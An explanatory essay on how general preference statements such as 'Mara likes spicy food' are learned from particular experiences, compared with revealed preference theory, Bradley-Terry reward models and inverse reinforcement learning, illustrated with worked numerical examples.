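# Learning what someone likes in general from particular experiences, and how this differs from inferring preferences from choices

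## What a general preference statement is, and what it is learned from

A general preference statement is a claim about what someone likes across many situations, such as "she likes spicy food" or "he prefers to work alone". People base such claims about themselves and each other on particular experiences, such as meals, evenings or jobs, and no single experience is enough to establish a general preference. Psychologists study how people learn their own general preferences from these experiences, and computer scientists try to build systems that do this for users.

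Economics has a well-known way of doing without such statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In this tradition, a revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what an agent chose when other options were available. Most economists did not go as far as Samuelson, but they still use choices to infer preferences. The word "preference" is now also used far outside economics, often without a definition. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on giving AI systems human values, found that most never define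 values and use "preferences" in their place.

### Six dinners and a curry

What a learner learns depends heavily on what it looks at, as an invented example shows. Mara eats six dinners, all on plates of the same size. An observer records who is with her, how spicy the dish is on a ten-point scale, and how many tenths of the plate she eats.

| Company | Spiciness | Tenths of the plate eaten |
|---|---|---|
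| Alone | 2 | 4 |
| Alone | 3 | 3 |
| Alone | 4 | 4 |
| With friends | 6 | 8 |
| With friends | 7 | 7 |
| With friends | 8 | 8 |

On one night the observer also sees her order a spicy curry when she could have had a mild one at the same price.

If a learner accepts only choices as evidence, its one usable fact is that Mara took the spicy curry from a choice set (the options she could have taken on that occasion) containing a spicy curry and a mild one. Under the simplest rule for inferring preferences from choices, one option counts as at least as good as another if the agent picks it from a set that contains both. So the spicy curry ranks at least as high as the mild one for Mara that night. The curries were the same price, so she didn't choose the spicy one to save money, but if it was the only one with lamb, she may have chosen it for the lamb rather than the spice. This learner can't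 use the six dinners because nobody recorded what else Mara could have eaten.

A learner who takes in the dinners as well can ask how the amount eaten moves with spiciness. The average spiciness is 5. Multiply each dinner's distance from that average by the amount eaten, and add up:

(−3)(4) + (−2)(3) + (−1)(4) + (1)(8) + (2)(7) + (3)(8) = 24

The squared distances add up to 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 28. The best-fitting straight line has a slope equal to the ratio of the two sums, 24/28, or about 0.86 tenths of a plate for each extra point of spiciness. "Mara likes spicy food" now looks well founded, and her curry order is consistent with it.

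We can then hold company fixed. Over the three dinners alone, spiciness rises from 2 to 4 and Mara eats 4, 3 and 4 tenths. Over the three dinners with friends, she eats 8, 7 and 8 tenths. The slope for spiciness is 0 in both groups, but she averages about 3.7 tenths alone and 7.7 with friends, a difference of 4 tenths. The same six dinners now suggest "Mara likes eating with friends".

The two statements make similar predictions for evenings like those in the record. When Mara eats a dish of spiciness 7 with friends, the spiciness line predicts 7.4 tenths and the company averages predict 7.7. If she eats the same dish alone, the spiciness line still predicts 7.4, but the company averages predict 3.7.

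Company fits the six points more closely than the spiciness line does (the squared errors total 1.3, against 4.8). But every dinner with friends was hotter than 5 and every dinner alone was milder, so the statement "Mara likes food once it is properly hot, and beyond that more heat makes no difference" fits exactly as well as the one about friends. This problem, where several different preferences fit the same evidence equally well, is called underdetermination. Even a hundred more dinners of the same two kinds would not break the tie, but a single hot dish eaten alone, or a mild one eaten with friends, would start to.

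Real meals combine possible causes in much the same way. Herman (2017), in *The social facilitation of eating or the facilitation of social eating?*, reviews diary studies in which people ate more in company at breakfast, lunch and dinner, on weekdays and at weekends. But groups also sit at the table longer. Herman reports that when one team of experimenters varied group size and meal length separately, meal length predicted how much people ate and group size did not, so Mara may simply eat more at long dinners.

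Eating a lot of something is also not the same as liking it. In *People serve themselves larger portions before a social meal* (Ruddock, Long and colleagues, 2021), 49 pairs of women friends served themselves a pasta lunch, once alone and once with the friend. They took larger portions when they were going to eat together, though the effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers measured how much each woman liked the pasta on a separate scale rather than inferring it from her portion. In every condition the women ate more than 90 per cent of what they took, so an observer who recorded only the share of the plate eaten would have missed nearly all of the difference. Mara's equal plates avoid that problem, but they don't show whether she ate 8 tenths because she enjoyed the food or because she spent two hours talking with a plate in front of her.

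### Preference, attribute, utility, valence

Philosophers usually define a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". The evaluation is someone's, and it compares two items, whereas "good" and "desired" evaluate a single item. By this definition, "Mara likes spicy food" hardly looks like a preference, because it doesn't compare spicy food with anything.

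Ledgerwood, Eastwick and Smith (2018), in *Toward an Integrative Framework for Studying Human Evaluation*, distinguish objects (persons, places and things) from attributes, which are features that objects have to a greater or lesser degree, such as spiciness or price. Liking an attribute implies a comparison between more and less of it, so someone who likes sweetness in wine prefers sweeter wine to less sweet wine. Liking sweet wines as a category doesn't imply that preference. Three people can like sweet wines equally well while one enjoys a wine more the sweeter it gets, another enjoys dry wines just as much, and another likes dry wines best. Similarly, Mara might enjoy every hot curry she tries without caring about the heat.

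An attribute preference also needs a class of things to apply to. A person may value loyalty in friends more than in coworkers, for example. "Mara likes spicy food" applies to food in general, but six dinners are weak evidence that she would like chillies at breakfast.

Ledgerwood and colleagues divide attribute preferences into two kinds. A functional attribute preference is how strongly an attribute predicts someone's liking across a series of particular things. A summarised attribute preference is the person's overall evaluation of the attribute as an idea, such as "I like spiciness". If the amount eaten can stand in for liking, Mara's 0.86 is a functional preference. If a waiter asked her whether she likes spiciness, her candid answer would be her summarised preference. Logically, the summarised preference should reflect the functional one, but in experiments the match ranges from very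 close to almost none.

An attribute can count as a functional preference if it predicts liking, even if it doesn't cause it. So Mara can have a functional preference of 0.86 for spiciness across these dinners even if her friends account for all of it. Six dinners are also very few for estimating this slope, since Ledgerwood and colleagues note that a reliable slope generally takes two to three times as many observations as a reliable average. They avoid calling such slopes "revealed preferences" because behavioural economists often use that phrase to mean behaviour itself, whereas a functional preference concerns how someone evaluates things.

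Utility, in modern usage, is a number that represents a preference. A utility function u gives option A a higher number than option B exactly when the agent prefers A to B:

u(A) > u(B) if and only if A is preferred to B

In this basic form, only the order of the utility numbers matters. If Mara prefers the spicy curry to the mild one, we can assign them 2 and 1, or equally 200 and 1. Older economists used the word "utility" for pleasure itself, which still causes some confusion.

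Valence, which is how good or bad an experience or thought is for the one who has it, is closer to the older idea. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) offers valence as its best guess at what human values rest on, but valence is hard to observe from outside. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, and that an intervention can suppress either one without affecting the other, so Mara could want the second helping without enjoying it much.

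### Evidence, product and use

Disputes about how to learn preferences often mix up what the learner starts from, what the learner concludes, and how that conclusion is used.

The evidence may be choices or behaviour more widely. A choice, in the strict sense, comes with a known set of options. Wider behaviour includes how much Mara eats, how long she stays, whether she hums on the way home, and what she tells people. Speech is a borderline case because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's answer to "which do you prefer?" can count either as more behaviour or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind.

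Learning what someone likes may produce a ranking of options or a general statement. In *Preference Handling*, a tutorial for designers of systems that make or support decisions, Brafman and Domshlak contrast explicit comparisons ("I prefer this flight to that flight") with what they call generalizing statements ("In a minivan I prefer automatic transmission to manual transmission"). A comparison is easy to interpret but carries little information. A generalizing statement covers many comparisons at once. For example, ten curries, no two equally hot, make 45 pairs. "The hotter the better", taken without exceptions, ranks all 45, whereas Mara's order ranked only one. But nobody can be sure how strongly she would mean the statement, or whether she would mean it in every setting.

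A general statement also differs from the rankings economists usually mean by "preferences." In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) argues that preferences in economics are and should be total, meaning they take in everything the agent thinks relevant. He also argues that revealed preference theory is untenable, and several philosophers have disputed both claims. "Mara likes spicy food" is about only one of the many things she might consider relevant when choosing a meal. If she orders the mild curry on a night when her stomach hurts, her total ranking that night puts mild first, but she still likes spicy food.

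The kind of evidence used to learn someone's preferences doesn't determine whether the result is a general statement, though this is easy to miss when comparing with revealed preference. A statistician could use a hundred of Mara's restaurant orders, and the menus she ordered from, to estimate how much weight she gives to spiciness. That would be a general statement learned from choices alone. One could also rank the six dinners by how much of each she ate without ever stating a rule. An objection to relying on choices is therefore not enough to justify using general statements.

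A statement of Mara's preferences can be used to predict what she will do or to decide what to do for her. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that rationalise someone's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. It sometimes makes sense to treat the two as identical. The paper lists five conditions that tend to make them differ: passive choice (such as accepting a default), complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future.

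Either statement will do for a cook who needs to predict how much rice to make for Mara and her friends. An assistant that plans her week must also decide whether to book more dinners in company, and a correct forecast that she will eat 8 tenths of the plate at each one doesn't settle that. Herman suggests that people eat together partly because friends give each other licence to overindulge, and Mara may be glad of that licence or may wish she used it less.

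### Four views and four disputes

There are four main views of how a learner should infer what someone likes in general from particular episodes. The first uses only choices as evidence and infers only the rankings they support. The second treats everything an agent does as a choice among possible courses of action. The third, a psychological account developed by Sotala, holds that people form concepts from experiences that felt good or bad, and that their values are such concepts. The fourth and most recent has language models read a record of the episodes and describe the person's likes in ordinary words. The views disagree about whether people summarise their own likes accurately and whether learned preferences carry over to new situations. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls a version of the second question the value generalization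 problem: people care about much more than their actions can show, so a learner has to predict the rest from a limited sample. The views also disagree about what follows logically from "Mara likes spicy food", and about whether a system that has inferred this should order her the curry.

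## What choices alone can establish about preferences

The view that admits only choices as evidence has the oldest and most exact theory of the four. Samuelson wanted to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis" because, according to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he thought a science built on something unmeasurable had a weak foundation. Purchases and prices could be observed, so he looked for restrictions on purchases alone that would give the same theory of demand as economists had derived from preferences. He found some of them, Hendrik Houthakker found the rest in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

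### Two shopping trips

Suppose Mara fills her freezer with curries on two shopping trips. On the first trip, a hot curry costs 1 dollar and a mild one 2, and she spends 6 dollars on four hot curries and one mild one, written (4,1). On the second trip, the prices are swapped, and she spends 6 dollars on one hot curry and four mild ones, written (1,4).

To learn anything from the first trip, an observer has to know what else she could have bought with the money. The bundle (2,2) would also have cost 6 dollars, so she chose (4,1) over it. But she couldn't afford (1,4) that day, because it would have cost 9 dollars. When she bought (1,4) on the second trip, (4,1) would have cost 9 dollars, so she couldn't afford that either. Her purchases are consistent, but they don't show whether she likes (4,1) or (1,4) better. She buys more of whatever is cheaper, and someone with a slight preference for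 either hot or mild curry could do that.

If the purchases are swapped, Mara buys (1,4) when mild curries cost 2 dollars and (4,1) when hot ones cost 2 dollars. She spends 9 dollars each time, when the other bundle would have cost only 6. This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which an agent who buys bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y never buys y when she could have afforded x. If Mara prefers more curry to less, indifference between the bundles can't explain her purchases, because on each trip she could have bought the other bundle and used the remaining 3 dollars for extra curry. No fixed ranking of bundles would then fit both trips.

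The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time. When there are three or more goods, an agent can satisfy it and still choose x over y, y over z and z over x. The generalised axiom rules out such cycles. It requires that if a chain of purchases leads from x to y, and the agent could have afforded the next bundle in the chain each time she bought one, then she never buys y when x would have cost strictly less. The word "strictly" allows for an agent who finds two equally expensive bundles equally good and sometimes buys one, sometimes the other.

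Afriat's theorem connects this axiom to utility. Number the purchases, and write xᵢ for the bundle bought on trip i and pᵢ for that day's prices, so that pᵢ·xⱼ is what bundle j would have cost on trip i. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom exactly when we can find a utility number uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for every trip, such that for every pair of trips

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The last factor, pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ), is how much more bundle j would have cost on trip i than the bundle Mara bought. We can read λᵢ as the utility of one extra dollar on that trip. The inequality therefore means that bundle j can be better than the bundle she bought by at most the utility of the extra money. If bundle j was cheaper, this upper limit on its utility is below uᵢ, so bundle j must be worse than the bundle she bought.

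In the first version of Mara's trips, both cost differences are 9 − 6 = 3, which gives

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂

If we set both λs to 1, any two utilities no more than 3 apart will do. We can give the bundles 0 and 0, or 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. After the swap both differences are −3:

u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive λs.

If a solution exists, it also gives a utility for bundles Mara never bought. For any bundle x, this utility is the smallest value of uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) across her trips. If both trips have a utility of 0 and a λ of 1, the utility of h hot and m mild curries is the smaller of h + 2m − 6 and 2h + m − 6. Under this function, each of her purchases was the best she could afford. Many other functions fit the two trips equally well.

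### What the method secures and what it needs

These two trips limit what Mara can consistently do next. Suppose all curries now cost 1 dollar and she spends exactly 5. If she buys five hot ones, she chooses (5,0) over (4,1), which costs the same. But on the first trip she spent 6 dollars on (4,1) when (5,0) would have cost 5, which implies that she prefers (4,1). The same reasoning rules out five mild ones, leaving four of the six possible bundles. This prediction is loose, but it could turn out false, and it requires no assumptions about why Mara buys curry.

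Economists usually want sharper predictions than this. In a passage that Beck quotes, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel say that economists commonly assume a family of utility functions with a few adjustable parameters, estimate the parameters from observed choices, and use the result to predict choices from unobserved sets of options. Most of the added precision comes from the assumed family.

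The method also depends on information that the purchases don't provide. The observer must know the options, the budget and the prices, and Mara's tastes must stay the same between trips. If the shop had run out of mild curry, or she had a voucher, or she was shopping for a guest the second time, the arithmetic above would compare the wrong bundles. A violation of the axioms therefore shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Passing the test can also show very little. If prices stay the same and Mara spends 6 dollars one week and 60 the next, she can fill her basket at random and still pass, because she couldn't have bought the 60-dollar basket with 6 dollars.

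### From bundles to attributes

The utility function for Mara's freezer takes two numbers, a count of hot curries and a count of mild ones. It doesn't include spiciness, so we could relabel the curries "red box" and "blue box" without changing the analysis. If the shop started selling a medium curry, we couldn't tell from her purchases or the function how much she'd like it. Even a complete and perfectly consistent ranking of bundles is not a general preference statement. To get one, an analyst must describe the options by their features.

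Kelvin Lancaster made this move in economic theory in 1966, when he proposed that consumers want goods for their characteristics. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden gave it a statistical form. An option's utility is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random term for everything the analyst doesn't observe. If the random terms follow a certain bell-like distribution, the type-I extreme value distribution, then the chance that someone picks A over B depends only on the difference between their two weighted sums, v(A) and v(B):

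P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B)))

Suppose Mara often chooses between two curries at the same price, one with a spiciness of 7 and one with a spiciness of 3, and takes the hotter one three times in four. The natural logarithm of her 3 to 1 odds is about 1.10, which, divided by the four-point difference in spiciness, gives a weight of roughly 0.27 per point. For two curries only two points apart, the model predicts that she'll take the hotter one 63 per cent of the time, even if she has never seen those curries before. This is a general statement about her preferences, but it is about spiciness only because the analyst recorded spiciness. If the hotter curries were also redder and the analyst had recorded only colour, the same choices would have produced a weight on redness.

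Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, applied a model of this kind to the sales records of an online wine shop. They grouped the wines by region, grape and price range. In the model, a customer's utility for a group of wines has three parts. The first depends on these attributes, with weights that differ from customer to customer, and the second reflects the wine's general popularity. The third consists of hidden factors, which the model estimates from which customers tend to buy the same things. The researchers suggest that these factors may reflect prestige or style, but the model produces only numbers for them, so identifying what they represent requires other methods.

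The shop recorded what people bought but not what they looked at. The researchers therefore assumed that a customer preferred any group of wines she had bought from to any group she hadn't, so someone who never came across Bordeaux counts as having turned it down. To offset this, they estimated how likely each group was to enter a comparison and gave more weight to comparisons that rarely occur. The method recommended wines better than a simple popularity ranking did, especially wines that were new to the customer. This is good evidence that attribute weights carry information beyond past purchases, but weaker evidence that they measure taste. The correction assumes that a wine's chance of being seen depends on the wine and not on the customer, so the method will treat a customer who dislikes Bordeaux much the same as one who never opens the French pages.

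The logistic formula's version for larger menus also assumes that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the options already there. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of lecture notes on the economics of preference estimation, illustrates this assumption with the "red bus/blue bus" problem. The same problem arises if Mara orders the hot curry and the mild one equally often, and the restaurant then lists the same hot curry a second time under another name. The model now gives each listing a third of her orders, so her predicted share of hot curry rises from a half to two thirds, though a real diner would presumably keep ordering it about half the time. Economists have built many alternatives that relax the assumption.

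### Comparisons as training data

Developers of language models use the same logistic curve, under the name of the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Annotators see a prompt with two possible answers and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), on the assumption that

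P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' verdicts as probable as possible. Only differences in score affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged. The developers then train the language model itself to write answers that score highly.

One number therefore has to represent everything an annotator cares about. Lambert's lecture on these training methods, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the influences on that number, along with the annotator's culture and the layout of the screen. Some information is lost before training starts. Annotators of early Claude models marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but in practice nearly all developers reduce such judgments to which answer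 was preferred. Like Mara's freezer function, the score also doesn't identify the attributes behind it. Longer answers may well tend to score higher, but someone has to think of length and check to find out.

Lambert also points out that real preferences change over time, depend on framing and are sometimes circular, all of which a fixed score rules out. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out exactly what training recovers when the assumption of a fixed score is false. The model fits only if each answer has a positive number h such that the odds of y beating y′ equal h(y)/h(y′). Odds must therefore multiply along a chain, so if A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A has to beat C by 9 to 1. The condition holds whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent sources. The researchers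 warn that it may fail when, for example, someone makes the better answer by editing the worse one.

When the condition fails, training converges on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the truth. "Closest" means having the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average is taken over pairs of answers, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data.

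Suppose three annotators rank three answers, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but in their pooled verdicts A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. If all pairs come up equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives the three answers the same score and predicts that each beats any other half the time, as though nobody had a preference. If the developers instead ask about A and B twice as often as about each of the other pairs, the fitted scores put A first, C second and B last, even though the annotators' tastes are the same. The model then predicts that A beats C, and that C beats B, 53 per cent of the time, when the true figure in both cases is 33 per cent.

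More data doesn't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on simulated comparisons among 16 items. When a Bradley–Terry model generated the comparisons, increasing their number from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the comparisons came from a process that broke the model's assumptions, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. In both cases, the scores kept getting closer to those of the best available Bradley–Terry model.

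Even when the model is right, the comparisons have to connect the options to one another. If Mara only ever compares curries with curries and pasta dishes with pasta dishes, her choices won't show whether she prefers curry to pasta, however many she makes. Pukdee and colleagues measured this property, which they call connectivity. To test its effect, they trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on the same general-purpose questions. Two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to the test questions, and the models trained on them picked the preferred answer 74 and 75 per cent of the time. The model trained on a third dataset, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78 per cent. Training on comparisons from the same source as the test gave 82 per cent, which the researchers attribute to larger gaps between the scores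 of the answers.

### Whether choice is preference

So far the difficulty has been that choices provide only limited evidence about preferences. In 1973 Amartya Sen raised a more basic objection, to equating preference with choice at all. As Lambert sums it up, Sen held that the two are different things and that revealed preference theory is too thin. Suppose one hot curry and one mild one are left, and Mara politely takes the mild one because she knows her friend wants the hot one. By the simplest rule, her choice reveals that mild is at least as good as hot to her, though she would have enjoyed the hot one more and would say so if asked. Sen later argued that people also act out of commitment, for instance to a duty or a cause, even against their own preferences.

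False beliefs can also lead people to choose things they don't prefer. Beck discusses the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what she eats next. It seems we have to know what people believe they are choosing before we can infer their preferences from their choices.

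The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, agrees that economists must take account of beliefs when they describe the options, but argues that they can still treat preference as nothing more than choice between options described this way. The description must match what the agent believes about the options and include any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice. On this approach, Sam chose what she believed was avocado. Mara chose between a mild curry and a hot curry that her friend wanted, so we can infer nothing from her choice about hot curries that nobody else wants.

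Beck replies that the second condition relies on information about preferences. The obvious reason a feature would change someone's choice is that she cares about it, so an economist who must list exactly those features is already using information about what motivates her. This counts against the claim that the method needs no information about motives. It is less of a problem in practice, because an observer can often discover which features matter by watching more choices with and without them. For example, if Mara takes the hot curry whenever she eats alone, this suggests that her friend's wishes belong in the description.

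Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives generality as the main reason to identify preference with choice. People choose from habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. A theory of consistent choice applies to all of them, and researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons. Critics answer that such a theory can't explain anything, because "she chose coffee because she prefers coffee" would just mean "she chose coffee because she chooses coffee". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that a theory can explain choices by fitting many of them into a single pattern, without giving their causes. Beck thinks economists can keep this generality and still give causes if they define a preference by its role in producing choices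 and leave open which mechanism plays that role.

In an example from Thoma's defence of revealed preference, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both in the kitchen on both days. He explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. A formal model of her choices can't use "coffee" and "tea" as the options, because her choices would then contradict each other. It needs options such as "coffee on a day with an important meeting", and in practice many more details, such as how much milk is left and whether she is running late. The flatmate's explanation relies on a general preference for coffee over tea, which isn't in that model. Thoma writes that, at best, we can infer it from her tendency to prefer outcomes with coffee unless something more important intervenes. So even on her defence, "she likes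 coffee" has to be inferred from the model's ranking of these detailed options.

How accurately an observer can infer preferences from choices depends on the range of occasions observed. Beck imagines an observer who sees Thoma's drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice this observer has recorded, but it will wrongly predict that the drinker chooses coffee on the morning of the next important meeting.

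## Treating all behaviour as choice

A learner that accepts only choices can't use Mara's six dinners, but a second view treats the dinners as choices too. Mara could have put her fork down at any moment, so when she ate 8 tenths of the plate, she chose 8 tenths over every other amount. On this view, we can infer preferences from anything a person does just as we do from choices, if we can work out what her options were. The idea comes from robotics, where researchers wanted machines to learn what people want from whatever people do around them.

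### From behaviour back to reward

The view builds on a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores how good each state or course of action is to the agent, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner sees the agent's behaviour and infers the reward function from it, using an assumption about how the agent plans. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on it in 2000.

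Suppose Mara's way home takes her past a noodle bar that serves only mild food. One evening she walks past it and goes ten minutes out of her way to a curry house that serves only spicy food. She could also have gone home without dinner. The analyst describes these three options by their features: whether Mara gets dinner, whether it is spicy, and whether she makes the detour. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. In this example, dinner adds 1, the detour subtracts 1, and the learner is considering two hypotheses about spiciness, that it adds 2 or that it adds nothing.

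| Course of action | Reward if Mara likes heat | Reward if she is indifferent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Noodle bar | 1 | 1 |
| Curry house | 2 | 0 |
| Home without dinner | 0 | 0 |

The learner also needs a model of how Mara gets from rewards to actions. The usual model makes better options exponentially more likely:

P(behaviour) = e^(β × reward) / (the sum of e^(β × reward) over all the options)

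The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better options. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best one. With two options and β = 1, the choice probabilities follow the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 1, Mara goes to the curry house 67 per cent of the time if she likes heat and 21 per cent of the time if she is indifferent to it.

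Finally, the learner applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it gave each hypothesis beforehand by the probability of Mara's behaviour under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If it started at 50 per cent for each, one trip to the curry house raises the probability of "Mara likes heat" to 76 per cent, and a second raises it to 91. The result depends on β. If the analyst had assumed a β of 3, the first trip alone would have raised the probability to 95 per cent, because such a careful planner would hardly ever make the detour unless she liked heat.

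Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula by assuming that we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many patterns of choice would fit that average. The formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which builds in no further information about how she chooses. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

Real behaviour takes many steps, and the weights could be any numbers, so researchers rarely compare two ready-made hypotheses. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard version. At each step, the agent compares the total reward she can expect to follow from each action. She acts almost at random when the totals are close and nearly always takes the best action when its total is much higher. The learner starts with some weights,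 predicts what an agent with those weights would do, and compares that with what the real agent did. If a simulated Mara eats hot food on 21 per cent of evenings and the real one does so on 75 per cent, the learner raises the weight on heat. It stops adjusting the weights when the simulated and the real Mara encounter each feature equally often on average.

The finished weights describe Mara's general preferences. If heat adds 2 and a ten-minute detour takes away 1, then Mara would walk up to twenty extra minutes for hot food. But the analyst first had to list heat as a feature, as with the statistical models of shopping.

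### A choice set for every kind of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning used demonstrations as its evidence, in which a person performs a task as well as she can while the learner watches. Jeon and colleagues point out that people reveal what they want in many other ways, often without meaning to. In their scheme, reward-rational implicit choice, the analyst specifies the set of options the person had and a mapping, called a grounding function, from each option to something the robot could do. The set of options may be implicit, meaning that nobody laid them out for her. The analyst needs the mapping because the reward function assigns numbers to courses of action but not to a shove or a sentence. The formula is then the same as before.

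| What the person does | Options the analyst assumes she had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every course of action she could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Pushes a robot's arm as it moves | Every push she could have given | The planned movement, smoothly bent to pass through the new position |
| Gives a spoken instruction | Every instruction that belongs to the task | All courses of action that fit the instruction, each equally likely |
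| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| Praises or scolds the robot | Praise or scolding | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

Suppose Mara's kitchen robot is about to tip a jar of salt into her soup and she switches it off. The learner treats switching off as choosing to have the robot hold the jar still for the rest of the evening, and doing nothing as choosing salty soup. It infers that Mara gives the first outcome at least as much reward as the second. Since the inference is about her reward function, it should also affect what the robot does with salt tomorrow.

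The choice set helps to interpret instructions. A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But if the speaker had wanted it to stay still, she could have said so, and the formula accounts for this by comparing her sentence with the others she might have used. Scolding is similar. Experiments have found that people praise and scold a learner based on how its performance compares with their expectations, so a scolding means "worse than I expected" rather than "bad". In principle, "I like spicy food" could be another utterance in the table, standing for all spicy meals, but someone would have to decide which meals those are.

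A learner can combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward function, which fails when a person chooses which kind of feedback to give. If Mara switches the robot off when she could have nudged its arm, her decision not to nudge it is also evidence about what she wants. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava, where the human could either correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, switching it off was the better choice, and a learner that took account of the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad. But when the simulated human picked the type of feedback at random and the learner assumed she had picked it carefully, the learner's beliefs went badly wrong.

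Jeon and colleagues expect the scheme to cover many kinds of behaviour, though not all of them.

### What a room can show about the person who lives in it

A robot can also infer people's preferences from the traces they leave. Shah and colleagues describe a robot that enters a room where Alice has been walking about and finds an intact vase in the middle of the floor. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact without having seen her move. Their algorithm finds the reward weights that make the room's present state most probable, taking into account every sequence of actions that could have led to it.

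They tested it in small simulated worlds where the robot's instructions left something out. In one, the robot was told only to go to a purple door. It walked over the vase when it followed the instruction literally, but went round it when it used the inferred weights. In another world, the robot had no instructions. It found two apples in a basket that it knew had once been empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. Robots using two rival methods, which only discourage changes to the world, picked none.

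In a third world, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running. The robot correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also wrongly inferred that she didn't want batteries. The two preferences fit the scene almost equally well. When the vase stood somewhere Alice had no reason to go, the fact that it was unbroken was no evidence of what she wanted, so the robot gave the vase a weight near zero and broke it.

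The algorithm also requires the length of time Alice has been there. Two apples in a basket suggest that she wants apples if she has had only a little time to pick them, but if she has had a hundred steps, she can't have wanted them much. Similarly, a half-empty jar of chilli flakes on Mara's shelf is good evidence that she likes spicy food if she bought it last week, but poor evidence if it came with the flat. The method also misses preferences for things that people did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

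In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method to simulated robots with moving joints, where nobody can list every possible past. They trained models to work backwards from the observed state, step by step, to actions that might have produced it. In some cases, the algorithm could reproduce a skill, such as balancing on a front leg, from a single state. But it couldn't learn from that state which features mattered. A reward function that could use any features might only reward being in the exact state observed, so the researchers had the algorithm learn its features separately, from other data. They also concede that some scenes are ambiguous. If Bob's room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, its state is a poor guide to how clean he would like it.

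### The scheme in recent work

More recent researchers have mostly used the scheme as a working tool. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, most of which involved simulated robots learning to move. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations and actions at once, and comparisons between such groups. These two are the closest to general preference statements. When the feedback had no errors, they generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did better in one swimming task.

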